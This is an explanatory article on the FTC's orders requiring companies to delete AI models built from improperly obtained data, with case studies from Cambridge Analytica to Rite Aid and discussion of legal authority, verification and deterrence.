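# Algorithmic disgorgement: FTC orders to delete models built on improperly obtained data

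## What algorithmic disgorgement is and why Rebecca Slaughter argued for it

Algorithmic disgorgement, which lawyers also call model deletion or algorithmic destruction, is an order to delete models or algorithms that a company derived from data it unlawfully obtained or used. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has included it in some orders since 2019, alongside the more familiar requirement to delete the data itself. The reasoning is that software trained on data a company had no right to use is still valuable after the data is deleted, and the company should not get to keep it. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner who led the agency for part of 2021, was one of the remedy's most prominent advocates.

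### The FTC and its orders

The FTC is the federal agency that protects consumers and competition. Five commissioners run it on staggered seven-year terms, and by law no more than three may belong to the same party, according to the chapter *Civil Government Enforcement* in the legal handbook *Antitrust Law Developments*. The president chooses one of them as chair.

Most of the FTC's privacy cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. An unfair practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so when a company breaks its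 own promises about data, the FTC usually charges it with deception.

Companies often settle. The Commission issues a complaint, and the company agrees to accept a consent order and give up its right to go to court, without admitting liability. After a public comment period, normally thirty days, the Commission decides whether to make the order final. A final order binds the company, and in early 2021 each violation could cost more than $43,000, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Everalbum Settles FTC Claims Alleging Deceptive Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

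However, the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. A firm that misuses data for the first time may therefore pay nothing and simply promise not to do it again, with penalties only if it breaks that promise. Much of the interest in deleting models comes from this gap, because deletion can impose a loss on a first offender.

### What a model keeps after the data is gone

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Suppose a photo-storage company wants to build a face recogniser and has a million customer photos. The program turns each photo into a face embedding, a list of numbers computed from the face. At the start the weights are random and the lists are useless. Training repeatedly runs photos through the program and adjusts the weights slightly, so that two photos produce similar lists only when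 they show the same person. After enough rounds, the program can also match two photos of a person whose face was never in the collection.

Now the company deletes all million customer photos. The weights are stored in a separate file and don't change, so the recogniser works as well as before. The company still has the product it wanted the photos for, and can sell it to an airport.

Noah Phillips described a real case with the same structure in *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's 2019 decision against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The app developer Aleksandr Kogan ran a survey app on Facebook that collected people's answers and their public "likes". He used both to train an algorithm that could predict personality from likes alone. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app, but Facebook at the time also let it collect data on their friends, so Kogan could score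 some 50 to 65 million people who had not answered any questions. Deleting the survey answers would have left an algorithm that could still score anyone whose likes Cambridge Analytica could find.

### From money to models

In ordinary disgorgement, a court or agency makes a wrongdoer give up the money it gained, which may be more or less than what the victims lost. If a firm makes a $2 million profit by selling a supplement on false claims, it hands over $2 million, which can go back to the buyers.

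Monetary remedies work badly when the product is free. A person who stores photos in a free app has paid nothing to refund, and the company's gain is the data and whatever it built with it. Deleting the model takes that gain away, and in this sense the word "disgorgement" fits.

In other ways it fits less well. When a model is deleted, nobody receives it, the customers whose photos went into it get no payment, and the public loses working software, which may or may not be a good thing. Disgorgement of money is supposed to match the gain from the wrong, but a deletion order may cover a model that gets only part of its value from the unlawful data, so the company can lose more than it gained by cheating. It can also lose less, because deletion stops future sales of the model but lets the company keep any money it has already made from it, unless the order takes that too.

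### The 2019 orders

The FTC first required the deletion of algorithms about a year and a half before its January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the company behind the photo-storage app Ever. Some accounts date the remedy to that settlement, which required the deletion of facial recognition models. *FTC, Federal and State Lawmakers Signal Focus on Biometric Data* (2021), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, described it as the first time the FTC had required this kind of action, which may be true for facial recognition.

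On 24 July 2019 the Commission accepted settlements with Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive. Phillips recorded in a footnote that both men had to destroy the information the app had collected and the algorithms derived from it. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy and did not answer the complaint. The FTC's *Final Order* against it, dated 25 November 2019, also required the company to delete "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly in the app's data.

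The FTC voted 5-0. Chairman Joseph Simons and Phillips, who wrote the opinion, were Republicans, and the two Democrats, Slaughter and Rohit Chopra, voted with them. So the remedy began in the first Trump administration, with support from both parties. This was easy to miss because, in the press release announcing the decision, the FTC mentioned that the company had to delete personal information but left out the algorithms.

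Phillips also wrote very little on the point. The opinion cites Supreme Court decisions that let the FTC write orders broad enough to prevent similar violations in future, then describes the deletion clause in a single sentence. It does not explain why an algorithm should be deleted along with the data, and because the company was bankrupt and had defaulted, nobody was there to object. Chopra and Slaughter made the public argument for the remedy later.

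### Chopra's "course correction"

The FTC announced the Everalbum settlement on 11 January 2021, nine days before Joe Biden took office. This vote was also 5-0, according to the agency's announcement, *California Company Settles FTC Allegations It Deceived Consumers*. The complaint alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, and that it had kept photos it had promised to delete when users deactivated their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete the models it had developed with users' photos.

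According to *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2021), Everalbum's business line, Paravision, sold facial recognition to clients in security and air travel, and the company allegedly used its free photo app as bait to improve that technology. The settlement made Everalbum forfeit what Chopra called the fruits of its deception. He contrasted this with earlier votes that had let companies keep technology built on ill-gotten data, and called the change "an important course correction".

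He named two of those earlier settlements, both decided 3-2 in 2019. In one, Google and YouTube paid a civil penalty but kept algorithms they had enhanced with illegally obtained data about children. The other concerned Facebook, which the FTC accused of violating a 2012 order, in part through its facial recognition practices. Facebook paid $5 billion and kept all its facial recognition technology. Chopra and Slaughter dissented in both cases.

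Chopra and Slaughter's dissents in the Facebook case are dated 24 July 2019, the same day the Commission accepted settlements requiring Kogan and Nix to destroy their algorithms. The FTC was therefore already willing to order algorithms destroyed when the people who held them came from a failed consultancy. The Everalbum order went further by making a company still in business give up technology it was selling.

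Chopra did not think deletion was enough. He regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty, and proposed that the FTC turn its past decisions on deceptive data practices into a formal rule, since breaking a rule can bring penalties for a first offence. He also noted that Everalbum had taken more care with users in Illinois, Texas and Washington, which had their own laws on biometric data. This is some evidence, from a single company, that legal risk changes behaviour.

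### Slaughter's argument

Slaughter had been working towards a similar view by thinking about deterrence. In an October 2020 speech, *FTC Data Privacy Enforcement*, she asked the FTC's economists to look beyond the harm to consumers and estimate everything a company gained by breaking the law, including "growth, opportunity, goodwill, and competitive advantage". She argued that the remedy should then be large enough for other companies to conclude that the violation had been unprofitable. A calculation of consumer losses would leave out gains such as a model trained on misused data.

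Biden made Slaughter acting chair at the end of January 2021, after Simons announced his resignation (Wilson Sonsini, *Acting FTC Chairwoman Slaughter Previews Potential FTC Priorities Under New Administration*). On 10 February she gave a speech titled "Protecting Consumer Privacy in a Time of Crisis" (reprinted on a Columbia Law School blog as *Acting FTC Chair Slaughter Speaks on Protecting Privacy and Data Security*). She noted that the FTC could not seek civil penalties under most of the laws it enforced, and asked how it could do more with its existing powers to deter violations and help the people wronged.

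Slaughter argued for algorithmic disgorgement by analogy with the FTC's routine practice of making companies give up the money they earn from deceptive marketing. In her view, a company that collects or uses data unlawfully should likewise give up both the data and the benefits it drew from the data, which in Everalbum's case were the algorithms. Her argument covers unlawful use as well as collection, which matters because Everalbum's users had uploaded their photos willingly. The alleged wrong was what the company then did with the photos and what it had told people.

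Slaughter paired disgorgement with a second remedy, notice to consumers. Her example was Flo, a period-tracking app that, according to the FTC, had shared sensitive health information with Facebook, Google and others after promising not to. The settlement required Flo to tell its users about the sharing. If a company only has to delete a model, the people whose data trained it may never learn that anything happened.

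In August 2021, Slaughter and two members of her office, Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal, made the best-known case for algorithmic disgorgement in *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, a Yale publication (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021). They called the remedy "innovative and promising". Their premise was that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it. For legal authority, they relied on the FTC's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation and on *FTC v. Ruberoid*, a 1952 Supreme Court decision that allows an order to go beyond the exact conduct that broke the law. They wrote that the remedy should show companies thinking of gathering data illicitly to train AI that it is "not worth it".

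They described Everalbum as the most recent use of the idea and cited the Cambridge Analytica order in a footnote. They did not present the idea as new that year or as Slaughter's own. Their argument about incentives takes up one paragraph of a 59-page article, and they offered no evidence that companies would respond as they hoped.

Most of the article is about other harms, and algorithmic disgorgement as the authors describe it would not address many of them. For example, they discuss a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it discriminated against women. Amazon had trained it on résumés from a mostly male pool of applicants. Nothing in their account suggests that Amazon obtained the résumés unlawfully, so there would be no ill-gotten data to justify a deletion order.

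For problems like that, Slaughter and her colleagues turned to other tools. Under Section 5, the FTC could bring deception cases against sellers who claim without proof that their software predicts which job candidates will succeed. It could also treat an algorithm as an unfair practice if it denies people an opportunity because of their race or sex. In lending, Slaughter and her colleagues wanted the FTC to encourage creditors to collect demographic data and test their own systems for bias. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act permits this, but very few creditors do it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires reasonable procedures to keep consumer reports accurate, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent before companies collect young children's data online, could protect children from some abuses. The FTC can also compel companies to answer detailed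 questions for industry studies, and Slaughter and her colleagues wanted it to use that power to find out how firms deploy algorithms.

In the article, Slaughter placed her larger hopes in new rules. Although the procedure is slow, she, like Chopra, wanted the FTC to use its rulemaking power under Section 18 of the FTC Act so that companies would know the limits before anyone got hurt. She also supported a federal privacy law with civil rights protections, and pointed to a bill that would make companies assess their automated systems for bias and correct any they found. She thought a moratorium might be necessary for some uses of AI.

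President Donald Trump removed Slaughter from the Commission in March 2025, and she challenged the removal in court. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that Trump could dismiss her over policy, according to ABC13 Houston's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* (2026). The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress bar presidents from firing FTC commissioners without cause.

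## What the FTC's deletion orders required

The best-known orders to delete models are against Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, WW (formerly Weight Watchers), the camera company Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Their wording varies, but each covers any models or algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from certain data. None of these clauses specifies a particular model, so a company can be subject to one without ever having built a model, as may have been the case with WW.

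| Company and date of order | What the FTC alleged | Models to delete | Deadline for models | Payment | Did the company agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, November 2019 | Lied to Facebook users about what its app collected | Algorithms or equations originating in the app's data | 10 days | None | No, it was bankrupt and did not respond |
| Everalbum, announced January 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and about deleting photos | Those developed with Ever users' biometric information | 90 days | None | Yes |
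| WW and Kurbo, March 2022 | Collected children's data without proper notice or parental consent, and kept it too long | Those developed with children's data from Kurbo | 90 days | $1.5 million penalty | Yes |
| Ring, June 2023 | Gave staff and contractors access to private videos, and had weak security | Identifiable ones developed from annotated recordings made before March 2018 | 90 days, unless technically infeasible | $5.8 million for refunds | Yes |
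| Rite Aid, March 2024 | Used facial recognition without reasonable safeguards | Those derived from photos and videos connected with the system | 45 days | None | Yes |

The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend also lists orders against the education company Edmodo in 2023 and the antivirus company Avast in 2024, according to Margot Kaminski's review *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (2025) in the online law journal Jotwell. He does not list Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that writers sometimes include.

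### Cambridge Analytica

The FTC charged Cambridge Analytica with deceiving people to get their data. Facebook users who took the company's survey saw a promise that the app would not download their name "or any other identifiable information", but it collected their Facebook User IDs, which link directly to their profiles. Phillips noted that the company and its partners added this promise after half the participants refused to share their profile data. Two further counts, unrelated to the algorithm, concerned false claims about Privacy Shield, a framework for transferring personal data from Europe.

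The company made its false promise to people who used the app, but it had to delete all the data collected through it, including data on tens of millions of their friends. The FTC also ordered it to delete algorithms and any other "information or work product" that originated even partly in the data, which would include the personality scores that Aleksandr Kogan's firm had matched to voter records.

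The scores may have mattered more to Cambridge Analytica than the algorithm did. Phillips describes Kogan's firm supplying the scores, and later the Facebook data behind them, but not the algorithm. Kogan was therefore the person most likely to have the algorithm, and the FTC reached parallel settlements with him and Alexander Nix.

The order took effect sixty days after service. The company then had ten days to delete the material and thirty to confirm the deletion under oath. If a government agency such as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office was holding any of the material, the ten days began when the agency returned it. The FTC also permanently barred the company from "receiving any benefit" from the data or from information that originated in it.

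Cambridge Analytica had to give the FTC the name and contact details of everyone with whom it had shared the data, but it did not have to ask those recipients to delete the data. This left a gap because, although Kogan and an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica had already certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data, Phillips found that other people or companies still had the data, models based on it, or both.

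### Everalbum

In February 2017 Everalbum gave its photo app, Ever, a feature called Friends that grouped photos by the faces in them. It turned face recognition on by default for everyone. In July 2018 it published a help article implying that face recognition was off by default, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, and users in most places could not turn it off until April 2019. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had used faces from users' photos four times to develop face recognition technology, and had put the result of one of those efforts into both the app and the services sold by its Paravision business.

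In the complaint's two counts, the FTC charged Everalbum with misleading its users about face recognition and about photos it had not deleted. The FTC also described how the company trained its models, but did not charge it with training them unlawfully. The models were probably the most valuable thing Everalbum had to give up.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* introduced the term Affected Work Product, which later orders reused. It defined the term as any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from users of the Ever app. Biometric information included ordinary pictures of an identifiable person's face. Read literally, the definition covers a model trained on a million licensed photos and one photo from Ever.

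Everalbum had thirty days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had ninety days to delete the Affected Work Product and face embeddings, except the embeddings of users who had expressly consented by then. It had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement.

If a user consented on day 80, for example, Everalbum could keep that user's embedding. But it still had to destroy the recogniser it had trained on the user's photos, even if every user gave permission afterwards.

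Everalbum could still build replacement models. It didn't have to delete active users' photos, and it could train new models on them if it first explained all its purposes to users, separately from its privacy policy, and obtained their express consent. This condition didn't apply to products offered only outside the United States. Everalbum could also keep anything the law required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, as long as it told the FTC what it had kept and why.

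### WW and Kurbo

Kurbo was a weight-management app for children as young as eight, who used it to record their weight, food and exercise. WW bought the company behind it in 2018. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), filed at the FTC's request, more than 279,500 people used the service between 2014 and early 2020, and at least 18,600 of them had a recorded age under 13.

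For years, a child could sign up alone by choosing an option labelled "I am at least 13". Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13 and could still use the app. Parents who signed up through the app received no notice about data collection until November 2019. Until August 2021, the companies kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it.

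All of this falls under COPPA, and the complaint's only count is about notice, parental consent and how long the companies kept the data. The government did not allege that WW or Kurbo had trained a model on the children's data. The closest thing to an algorithm in the complaint is the app's calculation of body mass index, which uses a standard formula not derived from Kurbo users' data.

The order gave WW and Kurbo ninety days to destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly with personal information collected from children through Kurbo, and to confirm under oath that they had done so, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter article from the law firm Wiley. The companies had agreed to these terms. Lawyers for both companies and the government signed the Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of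 Proposed Stipulated Order* (2022), and the court approved the order on 3 March 2022.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the Department of Justice announcement that the order required the companies to "destroy any algorithms derived from" the data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* called it the first such penalty in a COPPA case. The clause was the first of its kind, but it's hard to know whether it penalized WW. If WW had no algorithms derived from the data, it could comply by saying so in a sworn statement, and the clause would have had almost no effect on it. I would not count WW as a company that lost an algorithm, so the case is weak evidence of how the remedy affects a business.

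The order let the companies keep operating the app. It barred them from keeping any data they later collected from a child for more than a year after the child last used Kurbo, a limit that would make no sense if the app had to close. They could also keep the old data if they had since obtained parents' consent.

WW paid $1.5 million because COPPA allows penalties for a first offence. Everalbum, whose case was not brought under COPPA, paid nothing. WW's payment comes to about $81 for each user known to be under 13, and the maximum penalty was $43,792 per violation.

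### Ring

Ring, which Amazon owns, sells doorbells and home security cameras, and people often put the cameras in bedrooms and nurseries. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that before September 2017 Ring gave every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, full access to every customer's videos. One employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women. The FTC also blamed weak security for attacks that compromised the devices of more than 55,000 US customers.

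Some of the Ring staff who reviewed videos for legitimate business reasons labelled people and objects in customers' recordings to train algorithms. The FTC alleged that Ring had not properly told customers about this or obtained their consent. Until December 2017, its terms mentioned using recordings for product improvement but did not explain that people would watch them.

The court entered the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) on 16 June. The order gave Ring thirty days to delete recordings collected before 1 March 2018 that its staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research and development, and ninety days to delete face embeddings collected before the same date. In early 2018, around the cut-off date, Ring began limiting its research to publicly posted videos and videos from people who had agreed in writing.

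In its press release, the FTC described the clause as covering "any customer videos" obtained "prior to 2018". The date is wrong by two months, and the description makes the clause sound much broader than it is, because the clause did not cover a 2017 clip that nobody at Ring had annotated.

The clause on models is also narrower than Everalbum's. It defines Affected Work Product as models or algorithms that Ring has identified, or could reasonably identify, as developed at least partly from the review and annotation of those recordings. If Ring's records were too poor to connect a model to the recordings, Ring might not have to delete it. This spares a company from searching for connections it cannot find, but it also rewards bad record-keeping.

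Ring could also keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible". Its chief executive would then have to identify the model in a sworn statement to the FTC and give a reasonable explanation. The order doesn't define infeasibility, and it isn't obvious what would qualify, since a company can normally delete a file on its own servers. Software already running on cameras in customers' homes might qualify. The Everalbum order had no such exception.

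### Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. It worked with two outside companies to build a database of tens of thousands of images, many of low quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to produce them in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. Acting on these alerts, employees followed customers, searched them, called the police and accused them of theft in front of their families.

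The FTC's case was about how Rite Aid used this technology. The agency alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, asked its vendors whether they had tested it, kept out low-quality images or trained employees properly. In the FTC's *Decision* of 5 March 2024, the Commission summarised the charge as using facial recognition without reasonable steps to address the risk of harm. (It also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 order on data security.)

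Whitney and Norman (2024) wrote in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that the FTC's enforcement against unfair and deceptive data practices had centred on the absence of consent. That fairly describes Everalbum, WW and part of the Ring case. Rite Aid is unusual because, although the company did not tell customers about its system, telling them would not have made a false accusation of theft any less harmful.

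The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. It also gave the company forty-five days to delete all photos and videos of consumers that it had used or collected in connection with the system, along with "any data, models, or algorithms" derived from them. Rite Aid, which was in bankruptcy at the time, agreed to these terms without admitting the allegations.

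Unlike Cambridge Analytica, Rite Aid had to pursue copies held by others. Within sixty days it had to identify every third party, other than government bodies, that had received the images or anything derived from them. It had to send each one the complaint and the order, tell it to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward any replies to the FTC. But the order binds Rite Aid and those acting in concert with it, so it's unclear what would happen to an independent company that ignored the instruction.

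The Rite Aid order probably did not require the destruction of the facial recognition software that had misidentified people. Suppose a vendor trained its recogniser on other people's faces and then sold it to Rite Aid, which loaded in its own photos of suspects. The embeddings computed from those photos would have to be deleted because they are derived from Rite Aid's images, but the recogniser is not derived from them, so the vendor could still sell it to another shop. The clause would cover the recogniser only if the vendor had also used Rite Aid's images to train or improve it, and the FTC's announcement does not mention any such training.

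### Data-based and use-based disgorgement

The legal scholar Christina Lee sees Rite Aid as a shift in the remedy's purpose. As Kaminski explains her argument, the FTC has been using two remedies that work the same way but have different justifications. Data-based disgorgement is meant to keep a company from profiting from a model it trained on data it should not have used, while use-based disgorgement is meant to address the harm a model does when it is used. Lee compares use-based disgorgement to a product recall, which depends on a dangerous defect and doesn't require proof of wrongdoing.

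A company's options depend on whether the order is based on how it obtained the data or how the model is used. If a company trained an accurate face recogniser on misused photos, it can train a new one on photos it has permission to use. If a recogniser keeps mistaking innocent shoppers for thieves, the company has to fix or withdraw it, even if it had permission to use the training photos. A use-based order could also cover a tool like Amazon's discriminatory hiring tool, which a data-based order probably could not.

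The orders against Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and WW are data-based, as is the deletion clause in Ring's order. Everalbum belongs in this group even though its users uploaded their photos willingly, because the company misused the photos themselves. Use-based cases, Lee's second category, involve misuse of the finished model.

Rite Aid fits that category less neatly than the allegations suggest. The FTC objected to how the facial recognition system worked in stores, but it defined the models to delete by the images used to train them, as it had in the earlier cases. A recall would have to cover the faulty system regardless of whose photos trained it.

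Other parts of the order are closer to a recall. The five-year ban took the technology out of Rite Aid's stores. Before using it again after the ban, the company must assess in writing how likely the system is to make mistakes, including whether skin tone affects its accuracy, and it must repeat the assessment every year. It must also stop using any such system if it cannot control the risks. These terms would deal directly with false matches even if Rite Aid had no models to delete.

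## Whether the FTC can compel deletion, check it and deter others

Rite Aid and every other company that has received a deletion order from the FTC agreed to it, except Cambridge Analytica. No court has decided whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to delete a model. The FTC probably could in some cases, but it has no sure way to confirm that a model is gone. There is also little evidence that the orders have changed how other companies behave.

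### Untested authority

When Everalbum settled with the FTC, it waived all rights to contest the order's validity. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, notes that the FTC handles privacy cases almost entirely through settlements, so it has never had to name a specific source of authority for deleting models. He cites Goland (2024), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, for the point that no one has challenged the remedy. Goland traces it to the FTC's broad authority to order relief "reasonably tailored" to a violation, the same phrase Slaughter and her colleagues relied on. A company that fought an order could question whether deleting a face recognition model is reasonably tailored to a violation such as publishing a misleading help article.

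The Cambridge Analytica case could have produced an answer. The company's bankruptcy trustee commented on the draft order, and the FTC changed some terms about access to company records, but the trustee did not oppose the request for a decision. Phillips rested the order on the FTC's general power to make a company "cease and desist" from deceptive practices, without defending the clause on algorithms. (Wilf-Townsend calls this a consent order in a footnote, but Cambridge Analytica never consented to it.)

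### What AMG changed

On 22 April 2021 the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section lets the agency ask a federal court for a "permanent injunction", an order to do something or stop doing it. The law professors Cooper and Kobayashi write that for over four decades the FTC had also used it to make companies give up profits or repay customers. According to LexBlog, the agency collected $11.2 billion between 2016 and 2020, and had won $1.27 billion in the AMG case.

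The Court held unanimously that the words "permanent injunction" do not cover monetary relief. Slaughter, then acting chair, said it had ruled "in favor of scam artists and dishonest corporations". The think tank TechFreedom replied in a letter to two senators, *Reform of Section 13(b) of the FTC Act* (2021), that the justices had simply applied the law as written.

Wilf-Townsend argues that algorithmic disgorgement is misleadingly named and survives the Court's ruling against disgorgement. The Court confirmed that Section 13(b) still allows forward-looking orders that don't involve money. A deletion order fits that description because it stops a company from using a model in future and doesn't require anyone to pay. To get one from a court, the FTC would have to show that the balance of interests and the public interest favour it. Unlike a private plaintiff, it would not have to prove that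 it had suffered an injury money could not repair.

AMG also does not affect some deletion orders. Section 13(b) governs cases the FTC brings in federal court, such as Ring's, but the FTC issued the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum orders itself under its separate cease-and-desist power, and the WW case rested on COPPA.

Wilf-Townsend's argument is strongest when a model is still doing harm. He points out that language models have reproduced names and addresses from their training data, and that a model can infer sensitive facts about people who were never in the data. Preventing such harm is an ordinary use of an injunction. The argument is weaker if the model harms nobody and the only objection is to how the company got the data. Deletion would then mainly take away a past gain, and a defendant could argue that this is disgorgement, with a model in place of money. Slaughter's analogy with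 ill-gotten profits makes the remedy easy to understand, but it may not help the FTC in court.

The number of settlements doesn't establish that the FTC can compel deletion either, because a company can agree to terms that the FTC might not have won at trial. Ring, for example, agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds in 2023, two years after AMG. The same applies to agreements to delete models.

### Whether deletion replaced the lost money

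The first orders came in 2019, more than a year before AMG. Kaminski suggests that Chopra and Slaughter may have been building a replacement for the enforcement tools the FTC was losing, but the dates don't support this as an account of how the remedy began. The FTC made the Everalbum order final on 7 May 2021, fifteen days after AMG, but it had announced the settlement in January. That month, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) wrote that the settlement could create a "duty to delete".

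The commissioners might have expected the loss, since the Supreme Court agreed to hear AMG in July 2020. That could have influenced the Everalbum settlement, though not the 2019 orders. But the power to obtain refunds would have been of little use in a case about a free app. Deletion filled an older gap, the lack of penalties for a first violation of Section 5.

Kaminski's suggestion fits the remedy's later growth better. The orders against WW, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast all came after AMG. So did three orders that Wilf-Townsend lists against companies trading in location data: X-Mode in 2024, and Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla in January 2025. However, Lina Khan, who favoured the remedy, became chair in June 2021, two months after the ruling, and the FTC might have used it more often under her anyway. WW and Edmodo were also COPPA cases, where the FTC could still obtain penalties.

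In August 2022 the FTC took a first step towards putting the remedy in a regulation by requesting public comment on commercial surveillance and data security, in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. According to Wilf-Townsend, the notice showed that the agency was considering a remedy to stop companies "profiting from unlawful practices related to their use of automated systems". With a rule, companies could have known when to expect a deletion order, and a court could have had something more specific to review. No regulation dealt with model deletion when Wilf-Townsend published his article in 2025.

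### How the FTC checks

To check compliance, the FTC's Everalbum order required the company to submit a sworn statement that it had deleted its models and, a year after the order, a sworn report detailing how it had complied with each provision. The company also had to create records for ten years, including everything needed to demonstrate compliance, and keep each one for five years.

The FTC can also investigate for itself. The company has ten days to answer a written request for more sworn reports or records. FTC staff may interview anyone at the company who agrees to talk, pose as customers, and use the agency's legal powers to compel evidence. The order lasts at least twenty years, and each violation can bring civil penalties. Under the FTC Act, each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation. At the 2021 rate of about $43,000 per violation, keeping a forbidden model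 for a year could bring penalties of more than $15 million.

None of this proves that no copy survives. A model is a file, and an engineer can copy it to a laptop in minutes. A server log showing that someone deleted one copy doesn't rule out others. The order does not require the company to list the models it had, so the FTC may not know which ones should have been deleted. The order also does not require an independent expert to search the company's systems.

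The FTC could demand much of this information, but outsiders could not, because the order gives inspection rights only to the agency. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues more generally that regulators and independent evaluators need enforceable access to the evidence for stopping an AI system. For deletion orders, that could mean letting an outside expert examine training records and backups.

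Even a thorough search for the old file might miss its influence on newer models. Wilf-Townsend notes that existing models can help train later ones. Suppose a company uses an old face recogniser, trained on customers' photos, to sort a million licensed photos by person, trains a new recogniser on the results, and deletes the old one. Part of the new recogniser's accuracy would come from the customers' photos, even though it had never processed them. It is unclear whether the new recogniser would count as a model developed "in part using" those photos.

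The best check on deletion may be the company's own staff. Everalbum had to give the FTC's order to its officers and directors and to employees who managed related work, and collect signed acknowledgements. A company that secretly kept a model would need some of those people to stay quiet and an executive to risk prosecution for perjury.

### Paravision's report

Everalbum changed its name to Paravision in September 2021. Its chief executive, Doug Aley, signed the one-year compliance report under penalty of perjury on 5 May 2022.

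The report covers deletion in a single sentence. Paravision wrote that it had submitted statements on time "confirming it deleted the data required" under the order's three deletion clauses, which cover users' photos, face embeddings and models. This public account omits how many models there were, what they did, and when and how the company deleted them, though the earlier sworn statements may have been more specific.

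Paravision said that none of the technology it was selling had been trained on data from the Ever app. It said it had trained its current face recognition technology only on public datasets, images of employees who had consented in writing, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area, which had to obtain consent. It also described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world.

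If these statements are true, Paravision had a competitive product without the forbidden models within a year of the order. The company did not say when it replaced those models or whether they had helped in building the new ones. Deletion would have been a very small burden if Paravision had replaced them before it settled, but could have been a substantial one if the settlement forced it to retrain.

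Paravision shut the Ever app on 30 September 2020, more than three months before the FTC announced the settlement. Paravision put the gap between the closure and the final order at about nine months, but it was a little over seven by the dates. The app therefore had no users left for the order's rules on obtaining consent before training new models to protect. Paravision reported that it was in compliance because it no longer offered anything to consumers.

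### The case for deterrence

Whitney and Norman argue that model deletion changes a company's calculation because the company risks losing a vital business asset, not just paying a relatively small fine. Wilf-Townsend argues that deleting the data alone would deter too little. A large enough fine could deter as well as model deletion, but he sees no reason to expect existing damages to reach that level. Model deletion also spares the FTC from calculating the right fine.

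*Position* (2026), a paper on unlawfully acquired training data, argues that taking the data is the rational choice if the expected penalty is lower than the cost of a licence. It cites Everalbum as a precedent for requiring deletion of the model itself.

By the same reasoning, deletion deters misuse only if a company's expected loss from an order exceeds the cost of getting the data lawfully. Suppose a company can license photos for $5 million or misuse its customers' photos for nothing, with a 10% chance that the FTC will make it delete a model worth $20 million. The expected loss from misuse is $2 million, which is still less than the license. Licensing becomes cheaper only if the chance of an order exceeds 25%.

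How much a deletion order deters a company depends on what the model is worth when it has to be deleted. Models become outdated quickly, so a deletion order loses force over time in a way that a fine doesn't. Ring's 2023 order covered models built from recordings that were by then more than five years old. If a company has already replaced a model, it loses almost nothing by deleting it, and a higher chance of being caught doesn't change that.

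### What the record shows about deterrence

The best-known cases do not clearly show a business losing a vital asset. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt before the FTC filed its complaint. Paravision was selling replacement models within a year of its order. WW may have had no model to delete, and Rite Aid's order probably did not cover its vendors' software. Ring may have lost something valuable, but its order exempted models that the company could not reasonably connect to the recordings.

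Amazon's Alexa case could have been a much stronger warning to other companies. The case concerned recordings of children's voices, which Amazon used to train its speech recognition. In 2023 the FTC charged the company with violating COPPA and deceiving parents about deleting the recordings. Wilf-Townsend explains that the order did not make Amazon delete anything it had already built. It only barred the company from creating or improving models with recordings it was required to delete. Some writers still count the order as model deletion.

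No published study appears to measure whether deletion orders change how companies collect data or train models. The articles that Wilf-Townsend cites for a deterrent effect predict one without measuring it. A study could compare how carefully companies documented their training data before and after the Everalbum settlement, although new privacy laws and copyright lawsuits would make the cause of any change hard to isolate.

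Davis Wright Tremaine's early warning suggests that corporate lawyers noticed the remedy. Companies have to know about deletion orders to be deterred by them, but the warning doesn't show how clients responded. The remedy may well deter a start-up with one valuable model and no replacement, but the case that it deters a large company that retrains its models every year is much weaker.

### Orders and requests outside the FTC

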